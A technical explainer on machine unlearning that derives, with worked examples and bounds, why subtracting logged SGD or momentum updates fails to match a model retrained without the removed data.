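# Why subtracting SGD updates does not reproduce retraining

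## Removing training data by undoing steps, and what retraining would give

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. The most direct method is to retrain from scratch without those examples, but doing this for every request costs too much for a large model, so much of the field looks for ways to edit the trained model instead. One idea is to record the many small steps by which training changes the parameters, then subtract the steps that the unwanted data caused. The result differs from the model that retraining would give, because each step depends on the parameters that the earlier steps produced.

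### The training step

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters (or weights), written together as one vector θ. The loss L measures how far the model's outputs lie from the right answers on some data, and training looks for parameters that make it small. The gradient ∇L(θ; b) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on the data b rises as that parameter increases, so a short move against the gradient lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes such moves one after another, each on a small batch of examples (32, say). One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The learning rate η is a small constant that scales each move. A single step, on batch bₜ, is then

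θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; bₜ)

and the change it makes, Δₜ = −η ∇L(θₜ; bₜ), is the update. Momentum and Adam, two common refinements of SGD, also use averages of past gradients, so there the update depends on the optimizer state (what the algorithm remembers besides the parameters) as well. Plain SGD is enough to show the problem.

### Why anyone wants data out of a trained model

Much of the early work was a response to privacy law. Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever controls personal data to erase it "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies. Deleting a record from the training set does not change a model already trained on it. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, argue that this fails to protect the person, since a membership inference attack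 can reveal whether a record was in the training data, and a model inversion attack can recover what a class of training examples looks like. Language models sometimes reveal training data without an attack. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, cite the chatbot Iruda, which led to a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people.

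The European Data Protection Board (2024) has since issued an opinion on AI models at the request of the Irish supervisory authority. In *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data*, the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) lists the remedies open to authorities under the opinion, which range from erasing part of a dataset to erasing all of it, or the model. An authority may consider the possibility of retraining, among other factors.

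Other requests come from the developers. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, mention copyrighted text, deliberate misinformation, low-quality data and test questions that leaked into the training set. An attacker may also have planted poisoned examples to corrupt the model. In these cases the standard can reasonably be lower. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, leave out poisoning because its victims want to recover the lost accuracy, which is a far less strict demand than matching a retrained model.

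The word "unlearning" is now also used for tasks such as making a chatbot refuse questions about weapons. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training examples. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, prefer to call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples of it outside the specified set. Subtracting updates is an attempt to remove the influence of specified examples, and both groups judge such removal against a model trained on the remaining data.

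### Exact and approximate unlearning

The examples to remove form the forget set F, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set R. The retrained model is the one that training on R alone, from the same start, would produce. The starting parameters and the order of the batches usually depend on a random seed, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. Formal definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models.

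Yoon and colleagues adopt a definition in which unlearning is exact when, for any training data and forget set, the unlearned model has the same distribution as a model trained on R. In *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*, Ullah and Arora (2023) also require a match in everything the system has saved to help with later deletions. They call it "weak unlearning" when only the model matches. The difference matters for any scheme that keeps a log of updates, because the deleted data affected the log too.

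Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions be close, within a stated tolerance. A common way to say "close" comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. If U is the unlearned model and A(R) a model trained on the retain set, then for every set E of possible models

Pr[U ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ E] + δ

and the same must hold with U and A(R) exchanged. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning back. Certified unlearning is unlearning that comes with a proof of such a bound.

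Many papers compare only two individual models, the unlearned one and the retrained one. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) measures the Euclidean distance between their parameters and calls it verification error. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares their predictions instead, and defines retrain equivalence as an average squared distance between predictions on a test set that stays below a tolerance. The two measures can disagree because, as Thudi and colleagues point out, some permutations of a network's weights leave every output unchanged but still give a verification error above zero.

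Getting the forget set wrong does not in itself improve a model's score on either measure. If one photograph of a cat is removed from a training set that has thousands of others, the retrained model will probably still recognise that cat. A model that fails on the deleted photograph may therefore be further from the retrained model than one that was never edited. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the aim as removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set.

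### Three batches

However training went, the final parameters are the starting parameters plus all the updates:

θ_T = θ₀ + Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T₋₁

Graves and colleagues base their method, amnesiac unlearning, on this identity. During training, the model's owner records which examples went into each batch and saves the update from every batch that contains data someone might later want removed. When someone requests a removal, the owner subtracts the saved updates of the affected batches from the final parameters.

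The same paper explains the flaw using three batches. Suppose a model trains on b0, b1 and b2, in that order, and the owner then undoes b1 by subtracting its update. The result is generally not the model that training on b0 and b2 alone would have given. In the original run, b0 moves the parameters from θ₀ to θ₁, b1 moves them to θ₂, and the third step takes the gradient of b2's loss at θ₂. Subtracting b1's update therefore leaves θ₀ plus the update from b0 and the b2 update computed at θ₂. Training without b1 gives the same b0 update but takes b2's gradient at θ₁, which generally gives a different b2 update.

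So b1 influenced the final parameters in two ways, through its own update and through its effect on b2's update. Only the first is logged under b1, and the second is part of the update logged under b2. This is called path dependence. Each update depends on the parameters at which it is computed, and therefore on every earlier update. If b1 had come last, subtracting its update would have given exactly the retrained model, because no later update would have been computed from parameters that b1 had changed.

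Graves and colleagues reply that when few batches are affected, subtraction changes the model little and performance suffers little. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the result is close to the retrained model. The comparison is with the original model, which an owner could match exactly by subtracting nothing.

Subtracting a whole batch's update creates a further mismatch with retraining. If one forgotten record shared a batch of 32 with 31 retained examples, subtracting the update also removes what those 31 contributed at that step, which retraining would have kept. This happens once per epoch.

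Ullah and Arora reach the same obstacle from gradient descent on the full dataset, where every step uses the average gradient g over all n examples. Suppose we want to remove the last example, whose gradient is gₙ. The first step is easy to correct, because the average without that example is (n·g − gₙ)/(n − 1) and all the gradients were computed at the same starting parameters. From the second step on, the corrected run is at different parameters, so the old gradients no longer apply and we may have to retrain from there. They call this "adaptivity". Bourtoule and colleagues list it among the reasons unlearning is hard, under the heading that training is incremental.

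Subtraction does give exact removal in some cases. If you store the sum and count of a list of numbers, you can remove one entry and recover the exact average of the others, because no number in the list depended on another. Bourtoule and colleagues describe earlier work that achieves exact removal in a comparable way for learning algorithms that fix in advance the order in which they query the data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) classifies such rollback methods as exact, but notes that exact methods typically need a particular training procedure and so do not apply to pretrained foundation models.

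### Five operations that pass for undoing

In papers on unlearning, "undoing", "reverting" or "reversing" the effect of data can refer to at least five different computations. It helps to check where each one evaluates its gradients.

1. Subtracting stored updates, as in amnesiac unlearning, uses gradients from the original run, each taken at the parameters that run had reached at the time. The owner computes no new gradients. For the logged batches the accounting is perfect, and the whole error comes from the retained data: the updates of later batches, and any retained examples that shared a batch with forgotten ones.

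2. Adding back a gradient taken at the starting parameters needs no log. (SGD subtracts gradients, so removing a step means adding one.) Thudi and colleagues approximate training as if every gradient had been taken at θ₀, plus correction terms that involve the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Without the corrections, the order of the data stops mattering, and an example x contributes the same gradient once per epoch. To remove it they add (ηm/B) ∇L(θ₀; x) to the final parameters, where m is the number of epochs and B the batch size. They call this single gradient unlearning. It leaves the correction terms alone, because finding every term that involves x could cost as much as training.

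3. Gradient ascent starts from the finished model and moves up the loss on the forget set, θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ; F). It takes its first gradient at the final parameters and each later one wherever the ascent has got to. Jang and colleagues apply it to language models by negating the original training objective. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes their method as reverting the effects learned from specific sequences, which is easy to believe, given that only the sign differs from an SGD step. The place differs too. Even to reverse the very last step of training, ascent would take its gradient at the point where that step ended, while descent took it where the step began. For an example seen early on, the two points may be very far apart. Yu and colleagues class gradient ascent as local unlearning, meaning that it uses only gradients computed on the forget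 set.

4. Subtracting a weight difference obtained by fine-tuning takes gradients along a separate training run. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a pretrained model on a task, define the task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones, and subtract a scaled copy of it. To make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, for instance, they first fine-tune it on toxic comments, then move the original weights the opposite way. Rezaei and colleagues instead fine-tune an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters), from before the model met the forget set, and subtract the resulting difference from the final model. Their hypothesis is that a model which has already absorbed the data gives a poorer estimate of its effect. In either version the difference describes what the data does to a model in the side run, which need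 not be what it did in the original one. *Unmerge* (2026) also treats the forget set's effect as a weight difference, but constructs it from the forget set's inputs at each layer, with no separately fine-tuned model.

5. Returning to a checkpoint from before the forget set's first appearance, and training onward without it, takes fresh gradients at the new parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues save the parameters before introducing each new slice of data so that they can do this. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, restores the optimizer state as well and replays the rest of the run under its recorded settings, with the forgotten examples contributing nothing to the loss. Stopping at the checkpoint would also remove the data, but, as Rezaei and colleagues note, the model would lose everything else it learned afterwards. In the three-batch example, replay goes back to θ₁ and takes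 b2's gradient there, as retraining would. None of the other four operations recomputes the updates of the retained batches, and recomputing them is most of what replay costs.

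## Algebra: the difference between subtracting an update and never taking it

In the three-batch example, subtraction and retraining share the update from b0 and differ only in the point at which they evaluate b2's gradient. The error is therefore the difference between the two gradients, multiplied by the learning rate. The error formulas and worked numbers below are original derivations that use standard results from the literature.

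### One removed step, one later step

Write g₁ for the gradient of b1's loss at θ₁, so that b1's update is Δ₁ = −ηg₁. The two procedures end at

subtraction: θ₁ − η ∇L(θ₂; b2)

retraining: θ₁ − η ∇L(θ₁; b2)

The step from θ₁ to θ₂ is −ηg₁. Over a short distance a gradient changes by roughly the Hessian times the step, so b2's gradient at θ₂ is about its gradient at θ₁ minus ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the Hessian of b2's loss. Taking the second line from the first leaves

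subtraction − retraining ≈ η² H₂ g₁

Both batches contribute to the error. The gradient on b1 displaces the weights, and because b2's loss is curved, this displacement changes the update computed on b2.

This product is familiar in optimisation theory and appears in *Unrolling SGD*. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) writes each gradient in a run of SGD as its value at the starting point, minus the learning rate times its Hessian times the sum of the earlier gradients, plus smaller terms. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, calls the product an entanglement term and treats the expansion behind it as well known. In experiments on modular arithmetic, LeDoux attributes about 85% of each epoch's cumulative gradient norm to a component that depends on the order of the data. That figure covers every effect of order and comes from one artificial task, so it doesn't measure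 the size of H₂g₁, but it is evidence against treating later gradients as nearly independent of earlier steps.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and each batch has the loss ½(w − c)², where c is that batch's target. The gradient is w − c and the Hessian is 1. Let the targets of b0, b1 and b2 be 1, 4 and 2, and start at w = 0 with η = 0.5, so that each step moves w halfway to the current target.

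In the original run, b0 moves w from 0 to 0.5, b1 moves it to 2.25, and b2 moves it back to 2.125. The stored update for b1 is 1.75, and subtracting it from 2.125 gives 0.375. Retraining without b1 moves w from 0.5 halfway to 2, which gives 1.25. The gap is 0.375 − 1.25 = −0.875. The formula gives exactly the same value, 0.5² × 1 × (−3.5) = −0.875, because the Hessian here is constant.

The error comes from b2's update. In the original run, b1 had moved w past b2's target, so b2 lowered w by 0.125. Without b1, b2 would have raised w by 0.75. Subtracting b1's update leaves b2's downward correction in place, even though only b1 made that correction necessary.

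The original model, at 2.125, is 0.875 above the retrained value, and the subtracted model is 0.875 below it. Subtraction therefore leaves the verification error unchanged in this example.

Random shuffling does not average the deletion error to zero, although it does so for the difference caused by swapping two batches, A and B. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) shows that the two orders end about η² times a "bracket" apart, where the bracket for A-then-B minus B-then-A is H_B g_A − H_A g_B. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) gives the general version, in which all orders agree to first order in the learning rate and start to differ at second order. The bracket changes sign when A and B change places, so it averages to zero over random orders. Deleting A involves only the bracket's first term. Subtracting A's update leaves an error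 of about η²H_B g_A if A came first and none if A came second, so the average error is about half of η²H_B g_A.

After one later step at an ordinary learning rate, the error is of order η², which is usually small compared with an update of order η. N later steps contribute N such terms, so the error relative to the update is about ηN times the typical curvature. Once that ratio is near one, the approximation no longer holds and we need the exact expression.

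### Any number of batches

Suppose the retrained run uses the same start, batch order and learning rates as the original but skips every removed batch. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) likewise leaves the parameters unchanged for a step when a deletion empties its batch. Let d be the original run's parameters minus the retrained run's parameters at the same place in the schedule. The difference d starts at zero. At each later step, either both runs take an update or only the original does.

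- At a removed step only the original run moves, so d becomes d + Δ.
- At a retained step both runs move, on the same batch but from different points, and d becomes (I − ηH̄)d.

Here I is the identity matrix and H̄ is the Hessian of that batch's loss, averaged along the straight line between the two runs' parameters. Wu and colleagues call it an integrated Hessian. With this average, the difference between the two gradients is exactly H̄d, however far apart the runs have drifted, provided that the loss has continuous second derivatives. (Networks built from ReLU units have kinks where the gradient jumps, and there the identity can fail.)

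Following d to the end of training, each removed update Δₛ gets multiplied by one factor for every retained step after it. Call the product of those factors Pₛ, with the latest step on the left. Then

original − retrained = Σₛ Pₛ Δₛ

where the sum runs over the removed steps. Subtraction takes Σₛ Δₛ off the original parameters, which leaves

subtraction − retrained = Σₛ (Pₛ − I) Δₛ

In this gap formula, PₛΔₛ is what the removed update still contributes to the final parameters, and Δₛ is what it contributed when it was applied. Subtraction treats the two as equal. In the example, P is 0.5 and Δ is 1.75, so the gap is (0.5 − 1) × 1.75 = −0.875, as before.

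The product of (I − ηH) factors comes from work on a related problem, finding the training examples that most affect a model. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) used it in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to look for examples whose removal would improve accuracy. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought it into unlearning in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, with the same two cases for steps that do and do not involve the deleted example. Both groups replace H̄ with the Hessian at the original run's parameters, because H̄ depends on the retrained run's path, which is known only after retraining. For the same reason, the gap formula is exact but can't be used to avoid retraining.

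The replacement can make a large difference. If b2's loss were w⁴/4, its curvature would be 3w², which is 15.2 at the original run's position of 2.25 and 0.75 at the retrained run's position of 0.5. The exact formula uses the average curvature over the interval between these positions, which is 6.4.

Often only one record in a batch has to go. Qiao and colleagues then let retraining keep the original ratio of learning rate to batch size, so each remaining example keeps its weight in the step. Such a step does both things to d at once. The retained examples multiply it by I − ηH̄, where H̄ now includes only their curvature, and the forgotten record adds its own share of the update, δₛ. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the whole of Δₛ, so its gap becomes

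Σₛ (Pₛ − I) δₛ − Σₛ (Δₛ − δₛ)

The second sum comes from the retained examples in the affected batches, and it could be much larger than the first. An owner could avoid this part of the error by logging each example's gradient separately, but that would take far more storage and would not remove the first sum.

### Where the effect fades and where it grows

With one parameter and constant curvature h, each later retained step multiplies the effect of a removed update by 1 − ηh. This factor determines whether subtraction takes away too much or too little.

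When curvature is positive and the learning rate is moderate, the factor lies between zero and one, so the update's effect fades. In the worked example, it halves at each step. After five later steps, about 3% of Δ remains, but subtraction still removes all of it, so 97% of what it removes is error. The unedited model is then 31 times closer to the retrained one than the edited model is. Subtraction has pushed the parameters past their retrained value. I avoid calling this over-removal because the word may suggest that the data were removed with extra care.

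A general version follows from a bound that Hara and colleagues prove. If the curvature always lies between two positive numbers λ and Λ, and the learning rate η is at most 1/Λ, then the fraction of a removed contribution that remains is at most the product of (1 − ηλ) over the later steps. Subtracting the full contribution therefore misses by at least one minus that product, as a fraction of the contribution's original size. At a constant learning rate, the product tends to zero as the number of later steps grows, so in a long run nearly the whole subtraction is error.

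Even when curvature is positive, an update's effect may not fade gradually if the learning rate is large. If ηh is exactly 1, a single later step removes the effect entirely. If ηh is between 1 and 2, the effect changes sign at each step as it shrinks, and if ηh is above 2, the effect grows.

Negative curvature also makes the effect grow. If b2 has the loss −½(w − 2)², its update pushes w away from 2. The original run then ends at 2.375 and the retrained run at −0.25, so b1's effect has grown from 1.75 to 2.625. Subtraction gives 0.625, which under-removes b1 and leaves 0.875 of its effect in the model. After five such steps the effect would be 7.6 times the stored update, and subtraction would remove only 13% of it. This loss has no minimum, so it can only describe a region of a real loss surface. Such regions do occur, and Hara and colleagues note that the Hessian of a deep network is not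 positive definite.

A network's loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) approximates the product over K steps by exp(−ηKH), where H is the average Hessian over those steps. Under this approximation, later training shrinks an update quickly in directions of high curvature and mostly preserves it in directions of low curvature. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, about 90% of the update remains in a direction of curvature 0.01, and less than 0.01% remains in a direction of curvature 1. Subtracting the full update would therefore be nearly right in the first direction and almost entirely wrong in the second. Scaling the stored update down before subtracting it would fix the one-parameter example, but no single scale factor works for both of these directions.

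Bae and colleagues compute their estimate using a substitute for the Hessian that has no negative curvature, partly because negative curvature can make the calculation unstable. With this substitute, the exponential never exceeds one, so the estimate can represent an update's effect fading but not growing.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) provides evidence of fading in real training runs. It compares pre-training runs that are bit-identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one receives a 194-token passage in one row of a 256-row batch. Fifty steps later, the run that saw the passage predicted it better than its twin did, for all eight random seeds. By the final step, the difference was no longer detectable. Subtracting the passage's contribution from the finished model would then correct, at full strength, for an effect that no longer shows in the loss. The parameters may still differ in directions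 that do not affect the prediction of this passage.

Fading does not fully explain how much a batch matters. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each batch affected the final loss of Pythia-410M, a language model that they trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long time, and then gradually higher towards the end. The late rise fits the formula well, since the last batches have few steps after them. But fading alone would make the earliest batches matter least. Their high influence might come from larger early gradients or from early movement in flat or downward-curving directions.

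Subtraction is exact when every (Pₛ − I)Δₛ is zero. This happens when no retained step follows the removed ones, when the later losses are linear and so have constant gradients, or when the removed update moved only parameters that don't affect the later batches' gradients. With weight decay, subtraction is no longer exact in the linear case, because shrinking the parameters slightly at every step also shrinks d.

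### Removing more batches can shrink the gap

One might expect the error to rise with the number of batches removed. The worked example shows that it need not.

| Batches removed | Subtraction gives | Retraining gives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 1.625 | 2 | −0.375 |
| b1 | 0.375 | 1.25 | −0.875 |
| b2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| b0 and b1 | −0.125 | 1 | −1.125 |
| b0 and b2 | 1.75 | 2 | −0.25 |
| b1 and b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
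| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing b1 alone leaves the largest error of any single deletion. Removing b2 as well brings the error to zero, because b2's update was the only one that b1 had affected. Subtracting all the updates from any unbroken stretch at the end of training also leaves no error, because it returns the parameters to the checkpoint before that stretch. Subtracting every update returns them to their starting point, as does retraining on no data. The error is therefore zero when we remove no batches and when we remove all of them, so if it grows in between, it must eventually fall back to zero.

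Errors can also cancel. If two removed updates point in opposite directions with no retained step between them, they share the same P, and their errors partly or wholly offset each other. Worst-case bounds, which do grow with the number of removals, have to assume no such cancellation.

The table also shows that the errors are not additive. The gaps for removing b0 and b1 separately sum to −1.25, but the gap for removing both is −1.125, because P depends on which other batches are removed. When we remove only b0, its effect passes through two retained steps and P is 0.25. When we also remove b1, only one of those steps remains and P rises to 0.5. In a network, each additional removal also moves the retrained path and so changes every H̄ after it.

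Qiao and colleagues prove that their corrections are additive, meaning that the correction for a set of examples is the sum of the corrections for its members. The owner can therefore compute one vector per example in advance and add up the ones a request calls for. But this additivity comes from the approximation, which takes every Hessian from the original run and includes the steps that other deletions would remove. When b1 and b2 are removed, the additive correction gives 1.375, while retraining gives 0.5. Plain subtraction happens to be exact in this case.

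Deleting whole batches puts their method at a disadvantage in that comparison. Removing one example from a batch of 64 leaves 63 of the step's 64 contributions and most of its curvature, so the interaction through that step will usually be small. The interaction should matter more when a request covers a large part of many batches.

It should also matter more when the deleted examples resemble one another. Wang and colleagues use an approximate Hessian built from gradients to derive a formula in which a later example reduces an earlier one's influence to the extent that their gradients align. In their example, an early training text about quantum computing has little influence left at the end if many similar texts follow, because the later ones could teach the same things, but it keeps more if it is one of the few on its subject.

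Subtracting only the early text's update removes too much, because the later texts have already overwritten much of its effect. Removing all the texts on quantum computing also removes the steps that did the overwriting, so P moves back towards I in that direction and the stored updates become a better guide to what retraining would change. A request to delete everything about one person may resemble the second case more than the first.

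### Momentum

So far, each batch's stored update has contained only that batch's gradient. With momentum, it also contains gradients from earlier batches, so subtraction can fail even when the losses have no curvature.

In the form that Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, analyses, the optimizer keeps a running average m of past gradients. Each step sets m to βm + (1 − β)g and then moves the parameters by −ηm. With β = 0.9, the update stored at step s is

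Δₛ = −η (0.1 gₛ + 0.09 gₛ₋₁ + 0.081 gₛ₋₂ + …)

Only a tenth of the batch's own gradient has entered the parameters at this point. The rest enters over the following steps, in updates logged under other batches. By Sweeney's formula, with gradients held fixed, a gradient at position r in a window of K steps has acted on the parameters with weight 1 − β^(K−r+1) by the end of the window. At β = 0.9, that weight is 0.1 for the last gradient and approaches 1 for early ones. A gradient takes seven steps to have half of its direct effect on the parameters and 22 to have 90%.

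Suppose one batch has a gradient of −1, every other batch has a gradient of zero, and η = 1. The stored updates from that batch onward are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which sum to 1. Subtracting only the batch's own stored update removes 0.1 and leaves 0.9 of its effect in the model, because the rest was logged under later steps.

In an ordinary run, where the other batches do have gradients, subtracting the stored update also removes the contributions of earlier batches, which should stay. The terms in gₛ₋₁, gₛ₋₂ and earlier have a combined weight of 0.9 in that update, and the batch's own gradient has a weight of 0.1. Some versions of momentum omit the factor 1 − β, which makes every update ten times larger but doesn't change these proportions.

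The error is now of order η, the same as the update, whereas a single later step of plain SGD gave an error of order η². Sweeney finds a corresponding change in the effect of batch order. In deterministic replays from one saved optimizer state, the variance due to batch order grew as the learning rate to the power 4.00 for SGD and 2.00 for momentum. Since variance is a squared difference, the differences grew as η² and η.

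If the removed batch is the last one and retraining skips its step entirely, subtracting the stored update recovers the right parameters. The optimizer state is still wrong, because the momentum buffer m contains the removed gradient. If training resumes from that state, later updates will apply the remaining nine tenths of that gradient's contribution to the model after the supposed deletion.

An owner who logged gradients instead of updates could do better by subtracting each removed gradient at the full weight it had reached. For linear losses, this would match retraining exactly if the retrained run went through the deleted step with a zero gradient instead of skipping it. For curved losses, the changes that the removed batch caused in later gradients would remain.

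Adam adds another way for a removed batch to affect later steps, because it divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, and the removed batch contributed to that measure. If we hold the divisor fixed, the weights look much like those of plain momentum. For AdamW, a common variant, Sweeney calculates that they fall from 0.815 to 0.100 across a 16-step window. If we let the divisor vary, an unusually large removed gradient also makes later steps smaller, including steps on otherwise unrelated batches.

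## Bounds: growth with later steps and with the number of batches removed

The gap formula is exact, but evaluating it requires a retrained model. To bound the gap before retraining, we can replace the unknown gradients and Hessians with upper limits on their size. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used such limits in *Train faster, generalize better* to explain why models trained by SGD perform well on unseen data. They showed that replacing one training example changes the trained model only slightly. Their proof compares two training runs that have the same start and batch order and differ only where the replaced example comes up. Skipping a batch produces nearly the same setup. The bounds for skipped steps and the worked numbers below are this report's own adaptations of their argument.

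### What later steps can do to a difference

Let D be the distance between the weights of the original run and the retrained run at the same place in the schedule. Suppose that every gradient has norm at most G and every curvature has absolute value at most Λ.

At a step where the two runs use different examples, each may move by up to ηG, so Hardt and colleagues allow D to grow by 2ηG. At a skipped step only the original run moves, and D grows by at most ηG. A step that both runs take multiplies D by at most a certain factor, which depends on the loss:

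- If the curvature is at least λ > 0 in every direction (a strongly convex loss), the factor is 1 − ηλ for η ≤ 1/Λ, as in the bound of Hara and colleagues.
- If the curvature is never negative (a convex loss), the factor is 1, for any η up to 2/Λ.
- If the curvature may be negative, as in a neural network, the factor is 1 + ηΛ.

For m removed steps, with kₛ retained steps after removed step s, the original and retrained models therefore end within these distances of each other:

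strongly convex: D ≤ ηG · Σₛ (1 − ηλ)^kₛ

convex: D ≤ mηG

general smooth: D ≤ ηG · Σₛ (1 + ηΛ)^kₛ

Each removed step adds one term, so the bounds grow roughly in proportion to m when the removals come at similar points in training. The bounds differ far more in how they depend on the later steps. The table gives the maximum size of one removed update's effect, as a multiple of ηG, for ηΛ = 0.01 and ηλ = 0.001.

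| Later steps | Strongly convex | Convex | General smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ |

In the strongly convex case, D stays bounded even if training and removals continue forever. If one step in every hundred is removed, D levels off at about G/(100λ).

These bounds apply to the error from leaving the model unchanged. Subtracting the stored updates changes that error from PₛΔₛ to (Pₛ − I)Δₛ. For a convex loss with N later steps and η ≤ 1/Λ, the new error is at most NηΛ times the removed update and never more than twice it. At ηΛ = 0.01, subtraction therefore has the better guarantee for the first hundred later steps. After that, convexity alone doesn't guarantee that subtraction is better than leaving the model unchanged.

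Subtracting an update can leave an error almost twice as long as the update. Suppose η = 1/Λ and each later batch has curvature in only one direction, which turns slightly from one batch to the next. Each step erases the part of the difference between the original and retrained weights that lies along that direction, and the remainder turns as the direction turns. After 100 steps of 1.8 degrees each, the difference points opposite to the original update and still has 95% of its original length. Subtracting the update then leaves an error 1.95 times as long as the update.

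### How loose the general bound is

The difference between the runs can grow by a factor of 21,000 only if it meets the most negative curvature allowed at every one of 1,000 steps. The assumption that gradients have length at most G rules this out. Two such gradients differ by at most 2G, so a shared step adds at most 2ηG to D. Starting from ηG, D can grow by 1% a step for about 530 steps, until it reaches 200ηG. After that it can grow by at most 2ηG a step, so after 1,000 steps it is at most about 1,100ηG, about 18 times smaller than the exponential bound.

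No proof that uses only G and Λ can improve on that figure, because a simple loss attains it. The loss is a one-dimensional hill with a rounded top and straight slopes. The retrained run's parameter is just to the left of the top, and the removed update moved the original run's parameter just to the right. Every later step then takes the two parameters further down opposite sides. Proving that a real network does better requires knowing more about its loss than how steep and how curved it can get.

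Lowering the learning rate during training also limits the exponential growth. Hardt and colleagues let it fall at least as fast as c/t, where t is the step number. The effect of removing an update at step s can then grow by a factor of at most (T/s)^(cΛ) over a run of T steps. With cΛ = 1, the effect of removing a batch at step 100 of 10,000 is multiplied by at most 100. Their bound improves further because a randomly placed example is unlikely to come up early, while the learning rate is high. This improvement applies to an average over random orders, so it does not help an owner who must remove a particular batch that happened to come first.

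### Lower bounds

For convex losses, the distance between the original and retrained models reaches its bound, mηG, when every gradient is constant and the removed gradients all point the same way. But subtraction makes no error when gradients are constant, so a large distance between the two models is a poor guide to how accurate subtraction will be.

The convex bound also depends on smoothness. If a convex loss has kinks, its gradient can jump between two nearby points, so a shared step can push the runs apart. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) proves matching upper and lower bounds for such losses. With the usual learning rate of about 1/√n for a single pass over n examples, the upper bound is too large to guarantee anything, and the lower bounds show that this is unavoidable in high dimension.

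For non-convex losses, *Stability of SGD* (2021) constructs a loss on which two runs provably diverge, but by less than the upper bound of Hardt and colleagues allows. It concludes that their bound may not be tight over a wide range of run lengths, including runs that pass over the dataset many times. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (2022) gives a more discouraging result for a loss built from strongly convex pieces, where using a single training example sends SGD to a different minimum. After enough steps, the stability bound stays above a constant regardless of dataset size, so a larger dataset does not dilute the effect of a deletion.

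### From a distance to an amount of noise

Certified unlearning turns a bound on D into a guarantee by adding random noise. The unlearned model must pass the (ε, δ) test given earlier against a reference model. Without randomness, two models that differ at all fail this test for small δ. If both receive independent Gaussian noise on every parameter, a standard result from differential privacy says that for ε up to 1 they pass when the noise has standard deviation

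σ = (D/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 4.8 times D. Noise of this scale is added to each parameter separately, so in a model with a million parameters the whole noise vector is about 1,000σ long and may move the model thousands of times further than the deleted data could have.

Since σ is proportional to D, the noise for a convex loss grows in proportion to the number of removed steps. For a general loss, it may also grow exponentially with the number of steps after them. An owner could certify amnesiac unlearning by adding this noise. But in a long convex run, the bound for the subtracted model is twice the bound for the untouched model, so subtracting first would require more noise.

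Papers use different reference models. The definition given earlier compares the unlearned model with the output of ordinary training on the retain set. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, instead compare it with a model that was trained on the retain set and then put through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. They do this because the earlier definition requires ordinary training to be noisy too, which makes every model worse even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Their reference model has still never seen the forget set, but the certificate no longer guarantees that the unlearned model resembles one that ordinary training would have produced.

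### How many deletions a model can absorb

Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of examples an algorithm can unlearn while keeping its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible, even for the most harmful choice of deletions. An algorithm that relies on differential privacy and ignores which examples must be deleted can unlearn about n/√d of n examples, where d is now the number of parameters. Their own algorithm can unlearn about n/d^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, the first can unlearn about 10,000 examples and the second about 100,000, ignoring constants, ε and logarithms.

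Their method trains the model to the minimum of the loss and saves the Hessian there. When a deletion request arrives, the owner subtracts the deleted examples' contributions from the saved Hessian, which is valid because all the contributions were computed at the same point. A single Newton step (the inverse Hessian times the deleted examples' gradients) then moves the parameters towards the minimum for the remaining data, and the owner adds noise.

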